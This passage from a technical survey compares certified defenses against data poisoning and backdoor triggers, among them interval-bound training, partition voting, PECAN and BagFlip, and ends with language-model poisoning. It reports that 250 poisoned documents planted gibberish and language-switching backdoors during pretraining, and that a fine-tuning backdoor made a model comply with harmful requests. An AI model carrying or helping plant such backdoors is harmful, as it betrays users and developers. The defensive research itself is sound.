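These voting results don't apply directly to a model that predicts a number. Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on a network that predicts the steering angle of a car from a camera image. The network has four convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. They trained it on five driving videos that they assumed to be clean. They then fine-tuned the fully connected layers on a sixth video, which had difficult lighting and whose labels an attacker might have altered.

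Each fine-tuning batch of 10,000 images mixed 70% familiar data with 30% from the new video. In one test, the attacker could change 300 labels per batch (a tenth of the new images) by up to 0.01 each. AGT produced a range of possible steering angles for each test image and an upper bound on the average squared error. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate on the new video. The guarantee weakened as the attacker controlled more labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each label could move.

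A developer could adapt partition voting to this task by predicting the median of the base models' outputs. Suppose 51 models each predict an angle and an attacker can alter five of them. The median is the 26th-smallest value, and after the attack it must lie between the original 21st and 31st values. This bounds the prediction without tracking the weights through training, but each model would again train on only a fraction of the driving data.

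### The costs compared

If each base model passes over its own partition as many times as an ordinary model passes over the full dataset, training $k$ models processes the same total number of examples as training one, so it doesn't necessarily take $k$ times as long. However, the fixed overhead of starting and running each model adds up as $k$ grows. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi needed 0.33 minutes per model with 1,200 partitions and 0.27 minutes with 3,000, although the smaller partitions held less than half as much data. On CIFAR-10, training 50 models took 75 minutes in total, and training 1,000 took five hours.

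DPA adds more overhead after training than during it, because the developer has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction. Computing the certificate from the votes then takes almost no extra computation. With AGT, the developer uses one ordinary model and runs the interval calculation only for predictions that need a certificate.

Sosnin and colleagues also object that aggregation may require thousands of times more data than a single good model needs. This is true if every base model must be good on its own. On easy tasks such as MNIST, weak models can still form an accurate ensemble, but the ImageNet results show that dividing the data greatly reduces accuracy when data are scarce for the task. AGT doesn't divide the data, but it often needs large batches and few epochs, which can also reduce accuracy.

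| Method | Training | Memory | Each prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGT with intervals | 1.3 to 9.6 times as long as ordinary training in the timed experiments, for one budget | The weights, two bounds for each weight, and gradient bounds for the batch | One ordinary pass; a certificate takes about four times as long | One dataset, often with large batches and few epochs, and sometimes clean data for pretraining |
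| Exact program for the whole training run | 54 minutes for a model with ten weights | Variables for every example, neuron and training step | One ordinary pass, plus an interval pass for the certificate | Practical only for very small datasets; the test used 128 examples |
| DPA with full-size models | Similar to one model, plus a fixed cost for each partition | $k$ models | $k$ passes, which also give the certificate | Enough in each partition for a useful vote |
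| DPA with narrower models | 2.9 hours for 16 partitions of ImageNet, compared with 5.3 for one model | About the same as one full-width model | Six to eight times as long as one model with 16 partitions | Enough in each partition for a useful vote |
| DPA for label flips | One feature network, then $k$ small classifiers | One network and $k$ small classifiers | One pass through the network and one through each classifier | Trusted inputs; 50 labels per partition were enough on CIFAR-10 |
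| Smoothing with sampled models | Often 1,000 to 10,000 models | All the sampled models | One pass through every model | Small random samples for bagging; the full dataset for each model when adding noise alone |
| Smoothing with a linear classifier | One linear classifier | One influence value per training label for each test input | About the same as an ordinary prediction | Trusted features |
| Exact certificate for a very wide network | No training by gradient descent | For kernel regression, one similarity value for every pair of training examples | A comparison with every training example | Trusted inputs |

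## Do the certificates cover backdoor triggers?

The budgets compared so far limit only an attacker's changes to the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input, so a complete certificate has to cover both changes. Researchers disagree about whether partition aggregation can do this. Sosnin and colleagues write that AGT can be used to analyze backdoor attacks and that partition aggregation cannot. Wang and Feizi write that partition aggregation does protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would fail on a model trained without poison.

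### What the votes prove about an input with a trigger

DPA's theorem holds for any fixed input, including one that contains a trigger. Let $x$ be the original input, $\tilde x$ the same input with the trigger, $D$ the clean data and $D'$ the poisoned data. A backdoor attack fails if both of these equations hold:

$$\text{DPA}_{D'}(\tilde x) = \text{DPA}_{D}(\tilde x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{DPA}_{D}(\tilde x) = \text{DPA}_{D}(x).$$

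The vote margin on $\tilde x$ proves the first equation for any poison within the budget. Wang and Feizi assume the second.

Suppose 50 base models, trained on clean data, vote on three versions of a photograph of a stop sign. Ties go to "stop".

| Input | Votes for "stop" | Votes for "speed limit" | Certified insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked sign | 38 | 12 | 13 |
| Sign with a small yellow square | 33 | 17 | 8 |
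| Sign with a large sticker | 20 | 30 | 4 |

The unmarked sign's budget of 13 doesn't apply to the sign with the square. An attacker who poisons ten partitions can't change the answer for the unmarked sign, but could flip the answer for the marked one by making the vote 23 to 27. The large sticker makes the ensemble misclassify the sign without any poison, so the certificate is valid but the answer it certifies is wrong.

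The developer doesn't need to know the trigger to use the first equation, because the models vote on whatever image arrives. Suppose the attacker has poisoned three partitions and all three models respond to the yellow square, so the developer sees 30 votes to 20. These votes certify five changes, more than the attacker made, so an ensemble trained on clean data would also have answered "stop". So the statement that partitioning can't reason about backdoors is too strong. Sosnin and colleagues don't repeat it in the related-work section of their longer 2025 paper, where they call aggregation complementary to AGT.

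DPA can't certify an input in advance against every possible trigger. That would require finding the smallest vote margin over all allowed versions of the input. Even a trigger that flips only three pixels of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image can produce about 80 million versions.

### Triggers that work without poison

In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) tested DPA against two known backdoor attacks, and the results show how far Wang and Feizi's assumption holds. One attack targeted a malware detector trained on 600,000 programs, each described by 2,351 features. The attacker altered up to three important features in 600 harmless programs so that the detector would learn to associate those values with harmless software. At test time, the attacker gave malware the same values.

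With 3,000 partitions and a budget that covered all 600 altered programs, DPA certified 33.9% of the malware with triggers as harmless. By DPA's theorem, an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes. Some of these programs might have passed as harmless even without a trigger, but the attacker didn't need the poison in any of these cases. The assumption that a trigger won't fool a model trained on clean data is doubtful for this kind of attack, because the attacker picks features that detectors already rely on.

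DPA did much better on handwritten digits. The attacker added small patches to 0.2% of the training images, without changing their labels, so that a network would read other digits with the patch as zeros. An undefended network misread 84.9% of the patched test digits. DPA certified 80.9% of the patched test digits as correct and 0.5% as a wrong digit, and gave no certificate for the rest. An ensemble trained on clean data would therefore have read at least 80.9% of them correctly.

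### Verifying each base model

PECAN proves both equations together. It partitions the data as DPA does and then checks, for each base model, whether any allowed trigger could change that model's vote on the input. Existing tools for verifying finished networks can do this check. A model that fails it abstains. Let $N_1$ be the number of verified votes for the winning class $c$, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up $c'$, and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. The certified budget is

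$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - \mathbf{1}[c' < c]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

and PECAN gives no certificate if this is negative. The proof assumes that the trigger moves all $N_3$ unverified models to the runner-up and that the poison moves another $r$. The winner then keeps at least $N_1 - r$ votes, and the runner-up has at most $N_2 + N_3 + r$.

For the unmarked stop sign, suppose the check succeeds for 32 of the 38 "stop" votes and 8 of the 12 "speed limit" votes. The other ten models abstain, so the budget is $(32 - 8 - 10)/2 = 7$, compared with 13 under DPA. Each unverified vote for the winner lowers the budget by one, as much as a poisoned partition would. The four unverified votes for the runner-up don't change it, because they already count against the winner in the proof. The budget is smaller than DPA's, but it holds for every trigger in the allowed set.

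The distance limit on triggers and the budget for data changes are both symmetric, so a certificate computed from the poisoned data and the input with the trigger also covers the clean data and the original input.

Zhang and colleagues ran the malware attack with triggers of one, two and three features. The table gives shares of the malware with triggers.

| Features in the trigger | No defense: wrong | DPA: certified but wrong | PECAN: certified and correct | PECAN: certified but wrong | PECAN: no certificate |
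|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 25.2% | 49.4% | 3.8% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 35.3% | 3.4% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 33.9% | 29.5% | 2.2% | 68.4% |

PECAN's certified errors are ordinary mistakes, because the certificate implies that the ensemble would have misclassified the same programs with clean data and no trigger. The paper counts them as successful attacks.

PECAN's main weakness is that it often gives no certificate. With three-feature triggers, it certified only 42.4% of ordinary test programs as correct, while an undefended detector classified 98.4% correctly. An attacker could also use triggers to make the system abstain, and Zhang and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person. When PECAN output a prediction even without a certificate, it classified 89.2% of ordinary programs correctly but let through 25.5% of the malware with triggers.

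PECAN's published result on the patched digits is identical to DPA's. PECAN has a setting for patches that trades abstentions against errors, and the value that worked best on these digits makes it equivalent to DPA. The result is therefore evidence only for voting and doesn't test the check that PECAN adds.

Another method, Feature Partition Aggregation, gives each model its own subset of the features instead of a subset of the examples. A fixed trigger of three features can then affect at most three models, both in training and at test time. On the malware task, the method was slightly better than PECAN, with 34.3% of triggered malware certified as correct and 0.7% certified but wrong. When the attacker used three different triggers, it certified only 13.1% as correct, compared with 36.7% for PECAN. Feature Partition Aggregation also doesn't cover changed labels or inserted examples.

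### Bounding weights and triggers together

AGT can cover backdoor triggers with its usual test on the final outputs. Let $V(x)$ be the set of inputs the attacker can make from $x$ by adding a trigger. AGT bounds the outputs over all inputs in $V(x)$ as well as all weights in the parameter interval. If a prediction passes the test, no combination of allowed poison and allowed trigger can change it.

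In the one-weight model, two training steps gave the weight interval $[0.59375, 0.90625]$, and the classifier answers "yes" when the output exceeds 1. For the input $x = 2$, AGT can certify "yes" against triggers that move the input by up to 0.31, since $0.59375 \times 1.69$ is just above 1. If the developer could rule out poison, the weight would be exactly 0.75 and the limit would be about 0.66, roughly twice as large.

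Sosnin and colleagues tested this on OCTMNIST, a set of about 97,000 small retinal scans in four classes, one normal and three diseased. Their network, which had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons, classified scans only as normal or abnormal. They first trained it without the rarest class, drusen (deposits under the retina), using a robust training method that limits how much small changes to a scan affect the output. They then fine-tuned only the dense layer for two epochs, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. The attacker could tamper only with the drusen scans.

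Once the certified accuracy falls below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, the developer can no longer prove that adding the untrusted scans was worthwhile. With label flips alone, this happened at about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans. With changes of up to 0.02 to each pixel, it happened at about 500 scans. Certificates against arbitrary replacements were weaker, and choosing the clipping level involved a trade-off between certified and clean accuracy. In a real attack that labelled random drusen scans as healthy, accuracy dropped significantly but stayed within AGT's bounds.

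The backdoor test applied the same limit $\epsilon$ to the training scans and the trigger. Certified backdoor accuracy, the share of scans certified as correct despite any allowed poison and trigger, fell below 50% at $\epsilon = 0.009$ even when the attacker poisoned no training scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit is about two of the 255 steps between black and white. Without poison, the parameter interval shrinks to a single set of weights, so the looseness of AGT's training bounds did not contribute to this result.

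A low certified accuracy doesn't prove that such triggers exist, since the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Sosnin and colleagues note that tighter verification at test time would give stronger guarantees, but they also conclude that the network is highly susceptible to small changes. This would be a problem for partition voting too, because if small changes can make clean models misclassify inputs, Wang and Feizi's assumption fails and most of PECAN's base models would abstain.

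### Triggers under randomized smoothing

The distance limit in RAB, the Gaussian-noise method of Weber and colleagues, counts only the patterns added to training inputs. Like DPA, RAB compares two training sets on the same test input and doesn't show that the trigger is harmless to a clean model. A developer can also cover the trigger by adding the same kind of random noise to the test input. The trigger's squared length then becomes one more term in the sum of squared distances.

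BagFlip was designed to cover changes to both the training data and the test input. It adds noise to the sampled training examples and to the test input, and it certifies that the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ training examples are altered and a trigger changes up to $s$ features of the test input. The same limit $s$ applies to the features changed in each altered training example. A random sample may contain no poisoned examples, but every model receives the test input with the trigger, so only the noise can mask the trigger.

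Even without poison, certifying a prediction against a trigger requires base models that agree almost completely. For a two-class task with black-and-white pixels, applying BagFlip's worst-case argument to the trigger alone gives the threshold that the winning class's probability must exceed.

| Pixels in the trigger | Noise flips 20% of pixels | Noise flips 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.974 |
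| 2 | 0.969 | 0.9986 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.99993 |

A unanimous vote of 1,000 models proves only that the predicted label's probability is at least 0.993. With 5% noise, that is enough to certify against a one-pixel trigger but not a two-pixel one. MNIST images remain readable with 20% noise, but Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the noise to 5% for CIFAR-10 and the malware data to keep the models accurate. BagFlip's certified accuracy on both was poor.

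PECAN certified more than BagFlip on both of these datasets when the attacker could change one feature per input, although its certificates covered only small amounts of poisoning. With 400 partitions of the malware data, a certificate can cover at most 100 altered programs, or 0.017% of the training set. On MNIST, with 3,000 partitions, PECAN certified more images than BagFlip's original convolutional version when up to 0.63% of the training images were altered. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some images and PECAN certified none. This is partly because PECAN, like DPA, counts each alteration as two changes.

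The methods also differ in computing time. BagFlip took eight hours to prepare a lookup table for its MNIST certificates, while PECAN computes its budget directly from the votes. Training PECAN's 3,000 MNIST models took 10.5 hours on one graphics processor. Verifying each model is harder to scale. With a more precise verifier and 100 larger networks, certifying a single TinyImageNet image took 42 minutes.

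| Method | Triggers covered | Limit on poison | Result with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Whatever the received input contains, if the trigger fails on a clean ensemble | Insertions and deletions | 81% of patched digits certified as correct; 34% of triggered malware certified as harmless |
| PECAN | Every trigger in a set that the verifier can handle | Insertions and deletions | 29% of malware with three-feature triggers certified as correct |
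| AGT | Every change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel | $n$ examples in every batch | Below 50% of retinal scans at $\epsilon = 0.009$, without poison |
| BagFlip | Every change to up to $s$ features | Altered examples, with at most $s$ changes each | One-pixel triggers on MNIST with up to 1.63% of images altered |
| RAB | The trigger in the received input, if it fails on a clean model | Total length of the added patterns | 9% to 25% of inputs on which the attack had worked, for patterns of length 0.1 |

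### Which triggers a distance limit can describe

All the joint certificates require the developer to state in advance which triggers are possible, usually as a limit on distance. This works well for faint changes to an image. If each pixel value changes by at most 0.01, the picture looks the same to a person and should keep its class.

Stickers fit less well because a patch can turn a pixel from black to white, so a limit on the change per pixel would have to allow every possible image. A limit on the number of changed pixels fits better, but an 8 by 8 patch changes 64 of them, far more than BagFlip can certify. Such a limit would also allow the 64 changes to be scattered anywhere, while the patch has only 625 possible positions in a 32 by 32 pixel image. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a verifier built for patches.

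*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certification based on distance doesn't cover physical backdoors or semantic ones, where the trigger is part of what the input depicts or means. It also warns that some small changes should alter the answer, as when a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" makes it a "7".

In text, small changes that alter the meaning are common. Deleting "not" from a review changes one word and reverses its meaning, while a harmless rewording may change every word. It is also hard to choose a measure of distance. If a certificate compares sentences position by position, inserting one word at the beginning shifts all the others, so the whole sentence counts as changed. Counting each insertion as one change avoids this, but the set of possible triggers grows very quickly with the number of insertions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words,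 there are about a million ways to insert one word into a 20-word sentence and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ ways to insert three. Interval bounds also need a continuous range of inputs, which text lacks unless the verifier works on the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Even then, a small box around one word's numbers may contain no other word.

DPA's theorem doesn't use a distance between inputs, so it still applies when a review contains a trigger phrase. A large enough vote margin proves that an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the same answer to the review with the phrase in it.

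## Can training bounds and partition voting be combined?

Sosnin and colleagues describe AGT as complementary to aggregation and suggest combining the two. DPA assumes that one changed example in a partition can switch that base model's vote. AGT could analyze each base model's training and might prove that the model's vote stays the same after up to $r$ changes to its partition. An attacker would then need at least $r + 1$ changes to switch that vote, and the certificate could count $r + 1$ changes instead of one.

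### The cost of reversing a vote

Suppose an odd number $T$ of base models vote between two classes, and $m$ of them choose the winner. To reverse the result, the attacker must leave the winner with at most $(T-1)/2$ votes, which means switching

$$q = m - \frac{T-1}{2}$$

of them. Let $c_i = r_i + 1$ be the cost of switching model $i$'s vote, where $r_i$ is the number of changes it survives. Since the partitions don't overlap, each insertion or deletion counts towards only one vote, and the attacker must pay at least the sum of the $q$ smallest costs. The prediction is therefore safe against

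$$R = c_{(1)} + c_{(2)} + \dots + c_{(q)} - 1$$

changes, where $c_{(1)}$ is the smallest cost among the winning votes, $c_{(2)}$ the next smallest, and so on.

If nine base models vote 7 to 2, the attacker has to switch three votes to change the outcome. DPA assumes that one change to a model's training data can switch its vote, so it certifies two changes. Suppose training bounds show that the seven winning votes stay the same under up to 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 changes. Switching the three least robust votes then takes at least $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$ changes, so the combined method certifies three.

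The gain is small because the attacker can choose the weakest votes. The vote that survives five changes adds nothing to the certificate, and a third vote that survives none would erase the gain. But if all seven votes survived one change, the certificate would cover five changes instead of two. If AGT can't prove anything about a base model, the combined certificate assumes that one change can flip its vote, as in DPA. The combined certificate is therefore never smaller than DPA's for the same base models.

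Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, proved this formula before AGT existed. They also explain why making each vote more robust can be better than adding votes. To double its certificate, DPA needs about twice as many partitions, each with half as much data. Proving that every vote survives one change also roughly doubles the certificate, without dividing the data further.

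Combining the two methods would help most on tasks where the data allow only a few partitions. On ImageNet, Wang and Feizi's four-partition ensemble can certify at most two changes. If all four models agreed, the winner won ties and every vote survived nine changes, an attacker would need at least ten changes to switch each of three votes, so the certificate would cover 29 changes. AGT is still far from being able to prove that an ImageNet network's vote survives nine changes.

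### More than two classes

With more than two classes, an attacker can also move one of the winner's votes to a third class, or a third class's vote to the rival. Either change reduces the winner's lead over the rival by one vote, whereas moving a vote directly from the winner to the rival reduces it by two, but the indirect change may require much less poisoning.

For example, suppose nine models cast five votes for A and two each for B and C, and A wins ties. Each A vote survives three changes, so switching it takes four. The B and C votes survive none, so switching one takes a single change. Switching two A votes to B would make B win after eight changes. Switching both C votes and one A vote to B takes only six and gives B a win by five votes to four, so the certificate covers five changes. A developer who looked only at the winner's votes would wrongly certify seven.

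*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* shows how to find the attack that needs the fewest label flips in the general case. For each base model and class, the method takes as input the number of flips needed to make the model vote for that class. It then chooses one outcome per model so that another class overtakes the winning class with the fewest total flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of models. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds with 50 partitions and up to two minutes with 500.

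AGT could supply a separate threshold for each class, because its output bounds can rule out individual classes. The developer could raise the poisoning budget until AGT no longer rules a class out, and use that budget as the class's threshold.

The knapsack method certifies that the result won't change at all. For a developer who only wants to prevent one particular result, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* calculates how many votes the attacker must take from all the classes ahead of that result. The calculation assumes that the attacker can take each vote with one change to the training data, and its bound is tight only if this is true. Proof that some votes require more changes could therefore enlarge these certificates too.

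### Certificates that already count these costs

Hammoudeh and Lowd developed their method for ensembles that predict a number by taking the median of the base models' outputs. To prove that the median stays below a limit, they treat each output as a vote for "below" or "above", which gives a two-class election.

They retrained the base model to find how many deletions it takes to change each partition's vote. For each example in a partition, they trained another copy of the model without that example. If the outputs of all the copies stay on the same side of the limit, no single deletion can change the vote, so changing it takes at least two. They didn't test pairs of deletions because that would require training a model for each pair.

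The table gives certified accuracy with and without these costs. A temperature counts as correct within 3 °C, and a price within 15%.

| Task | Base model | Partitions | Examples in each | Budget | Every vote costs one | With proven costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Linear | 51 | 6,000 | 50 | 0% | 76.8% |
| Diamond prices | Linear | 151 | 320 | 70 | 38.6% | 62.4% |
| Spam | Linear | 25 | 160 | 10 | 57.3% | 73.2% |
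| House prices, Austin | Boosted trees | 51 | 240 | 10 | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| House prices, Ames | Boosted trees | 25 | 100 | 12 | 11.0% | 23.7% |

If one change to the training data is assumed to be enough to flip a model's vote, 51 temperature models can certify at most 25 changes. Proving that each vote takes at least two changes to flip raises the maximum to 51. The gains were largest for linear models, probably because deleting one example barely changes them. On the Austin house prices, these proofs made no difference, although each partition held more examples than in the spam test.

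The figures with proven costs hold only against deletions, while those in the previous column also cover insertions. Training all the extra copies also took over four hours, compared with 2.4 seconds for the 51 temperature models. Hammoudeh and Lowd applied the same costs to ensembles in which each example trains several models, as in Finite Aggregation. In one spam test with a budget of 90, this raised certified accuracy from 34.6% to 53.7%.

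*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses the kernel calculation for very wide networks to find how many label flips are needed to change each partition's vote. The ten-partition CIFAR-10 ensemble had a median certified budget of 219 flips, but could certify at most five if one flip were enough to change each vote. With 1,000 partitions, the median fell to 173. On MNIST, it fell from 356 flips with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200.

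These ensembles used strong regularization, a penalty on large weights that limits the influence of any one label. With weak regularization on CIFAR-10, the median instead grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. A few label flips could then change the prediction of even a model trained on a large partition, so most of the certificate came from the number of votes, as in DPA.

The same paper combined AGT with partition voting. The base models were linear classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network. For each model, the researchers ran AGT with increasing budgets until it could no longer certify the vote. They treated the first budget that failed as the budget needed to switch the vote to any other class. This is sound because switching to a particular class can't take a smaller budget than switching to the easiest one. The combination certified substantially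 more images than label-only DPA did on the same ensembles. The repeated AGT runs took so much computation that the researchers tested only small numbers of partitions.

PECAN also verifies each base model separately, but it checks triggers in the test input and still assumes that one changed example can switch a vote.

### Small partitions loosen the bounds

Partitioning works against AGT's need for large batches, because one changed example is a larger share of a smaller partition.

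In the one-weight model from earlier sections, if each update uses all $b$ examples in a partition, the interval after $t$ steps has width $r(1.5^t - 1)/b$ when $r$ labels have changed. For a fixed number of steps, the number of label changes a vote can withstand is therefore proportional to $b$. Dividing the data into twice as many partitions doubles the number of votes but halves the number of changes each can withstand.

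Suppose a model trained on 12,000 examples keeps its prediction after up to 240 changes to its training data. The table shows what happens when a developer splits the data, assuming that all the base models agree and ties go to the class they predict.

| Partitions | Examples in each | Changes each vote survives | DPA certifies | Combined method certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
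| 12 | 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 146 |
| 60 | 200 | 4 | 30 | 154 |
| 240 | 50 | 1 | 120 | 241 |
| 600 | 20 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Splitting the data into 12 partitions reduces the certificate because the attacker needs to switch only seven votes and can ignore the other five models. Hammoudeh and Lowd make this argument for nearest-neighbour models, where they estimate that splitting the data can halve the certificate. With more partitions, the certificate grows again because switching each vote takes one more change than AGT proves the vote can survive. Eventually AGT can't prove that a vote survives even one change, and the combined certificate is the same as DPA's.

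The last two rows are optimistic for most tasks, since models trained on 20 or 50 examples rarely all agree. More partitions also don't always help. In the kernel results for label flips, with support vector machines as base models, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly constant as the number of partitions grew, until a single flip could switch a vote.

Another obstacle is that AGT requires short training. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 partitions leaves 1,000 training images in each. A few updates on these may be enough for a linear classifier on good pretrained features, but probably not for a deep network that learns from pixels. Shortening training may make the base models less accurate and the vote margins narrower. Ordinary DPA with fully trained models could then certify more than the combination.

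### Controlling the training inside a partition

To prove that a vote survives poisoning, a developer has to control how each change affects training inside the partition, which plain DPA doesn't require.

An insertion can shift later examples into different batches, as it can in the sorted partitions of Levine and Feizi. The developer could avoid this by using the whole partition as a single batch or by hashing examples to batches. Dividing the sum of the gradients by a fixed number, instead of the current batch size, would keep an insertion from rescaling the other examples' contributions. If the software draws random crops from one random sequence, an extra image also changes the crops of all the images after it.

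In DPA, the developer can safely tune settings or compute image-scaling constants within each partition. Adding AGT also makes this a problem, because a poisoned example could alter those values and, through them, the whole training run in ways that AGT's bounds don't cover. The developer would have to fix the settings and constants in advance or derive them from trusted data.

Under DPA's pixel-sum hash, even a slight change to an image can move it to another partition. One partition then loses an image and another gains one, so AGT's rule for limited changes no longer applies. Assigning images by an identifier that the attacker can't change would keep each image in its partition.

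Defending against arbitrary insertions would require training every base model with the gradient clipping that Sosnin and colleagues use, and an insertion would still have a larger effect in a smaller partition. At a clipping level of $\kappa$, one inserted example can shift each entry of the average gradient by about $\kappa/1{,}000$ in a partition of 1,000 examples and by about $\kappa/50$ in a partition of 50.

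Label flips avoid most of these difficulties because they leave the images and their order unchanged and don't require clipping. Hammoudeh and Lowd wrote in 2022 that they knew of no efficient general method for proving that a base model is robust to insertions and deletions. AGT now provides one, but it appears that no one has measured how much it helps a voting ensemble under insertions.

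## Can either method protect the training of large language models?

Neither method can yet protect pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. Partition voting has produced certificates for fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more specialized data, but only for developers who trust the pretrained model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a pretraining attack needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They designed the poisoned documents to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned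 documents, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks less practical as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage. They saw the same pattern when they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

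The backdoors triggered simple behaviours, gibberish and language switching, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor. Still, an attack with 250 poisoned documents has already worked, and a pretraining certificate that covers fewer documents would not cover it.

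### The votes needed to withstand 250 documents

Each inserted document can switch one vote under DPA, so surviving 250 insertions requires a lead of 500 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 500 base models, even if they all agree and ties go to the winner. Models that write text often disagree, because several next words may be equally good. If 70% of the models choose one token and 10% choose the runner-up, the developer needs 834 models.

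The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting these into 500 partitions leaves 520 million tokens in each, which suits a model with 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. Such a model would be 1/23 the size of the smallest one in the experiment. Training all 500 small models would take about 1/500 of the computation used to train the 13-billion-weight model, but they would write much worse text.

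The developer could instead train a 13-billion-weight model on each partition. Training would process the same total number of tokens, but each model would train on only 0.04 tokens per weight. Generating a single token would require running all 500 models, which have 6.5 trillion weights in total. Wang and Feizi's rule is that the number of partitions should not exceed the amount of data divided by the amount one good model needs. If a developer needs all the available text to reach the desired quality, this ratio is 1, so the rule allows only one partition.

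A real attacker might also insert far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% is about 418,000 documents of the average length in their experiment. Withstanding that many insertions would take at least 836,000 base models.

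DPA's assumption that one document can switch a vote looks very pessimistic here, since 100 documents did not create the gibberish backdoor. Suppose a developer could prove that each of ten base models keeps its vote after any 99 insertions. If all ten agreed and their choice won ties, an attacker would have to switch six votes, using at least 100 documents for each, so the ensemble would withstand any 599 insertions. But the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail. Proving that would require training bounds for a transformer, the type of network used in most current language models.

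### What a certificate for text can promise

Fine-tuning data are easier to divide because a pretrained model can learn a task from few examples. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tune one copy of a model on each partition. The copies vote on the next token, the ensemble adds the winning token to the text, and the copies vote again.

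A certificate can guarantee that an output is stable, meaning no allowed poisoning can change it, or valid, meaning no allowed poisoning can turn it into a particular harmful output. These guarantees are nearly the same when there are only two classes, but a language model chooses among some 50,000 tokens, and many changes are harmless. For example, cleaning advice that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as safe.

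DPA's radius already certifies the stability of a single token. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which calculates how many votes an attacker must switch to make a chosen token win. The attack that switches the fewest votes takes them from the leading token until it is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on, giving every vote to the chosen token.

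Suppose 11 base models vote on the next action of a banking assistant. Six vote for "balance", four for "history" and one for "transfer", which loses ties and which the developer wants to rule out. Moving two votes from "balance" to "history" changes the winner, so the output is stable against only one change. Making "transfer" win takes at least four changes, such as moving four votes to it from "balance", which leaves two votes for "balance", four for "history" and five for "transfer". Three changes give "transfer" at most four votes, and the other two options share at least seven, so one of them has at least four and wins. The output is therefore valid against three changes.

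In general, if token $c$ has $v_c$ votes and the target $t$ loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest $m$ for which

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\bigl(0,\; v_c - (v_t + m - 1)\bigr) \le m.$$

The left side counts the votes the attacker must take from tokens that would otherwise beat or tie the target. The formula printed in the paper can give a larger number, because it starts from the votes the target already has. If the leading token has seven votes and the target has two, the printed formula gives five, although the attacker needs to switch only three.

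### From one token to a conversation

The votes on the tenth token depend on the nine before it. If an attacker changes the first token, the models continue a different text, and the certificates for the later tokens no longer apply. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify a passage against only as many changes to the training data as its least robust token withstands. If three tokens withstand eight, five and nine changes, an attacker with five changes can't alter the first, so the models vote on the second with the expected text before it. The attacker can't alter the second or, for the same reason, the third, so the whole passage withstands five changes.

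To check a harmful phrase, they append its opening tokens to the prompt and calculate how many votes it would take to force the next one. They again use the smallest budget, which is cautious because an attacker who wants the complete phrase has to force every token, including the best-protected one. A larger problem is that the certificate covers only the exact phrase. An attacker might still be able to produce a paraphrase, which would need its own certificate.

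Voting token by token is slow because every model must finish one token before any can start the next. The models can instead vote on phrases of several tokens. This spreads the votes more thinly, because phrases that differ by one word count as separate options. In tests with five-token phrases, validity budgets were similar to those for single tokens, at about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were more robust than earlier ones because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusal.

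Some attacks must also succeed more than once. If a poisoned assistant gives dangerous advice and the user asks whether it is sure, the attacker needs the assistant to repeat the advice. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the collective certificates of Chen and colleagues to this case by replacing the set of test inputs with a group of prompts.

### Tests on tool calls and preference tuning

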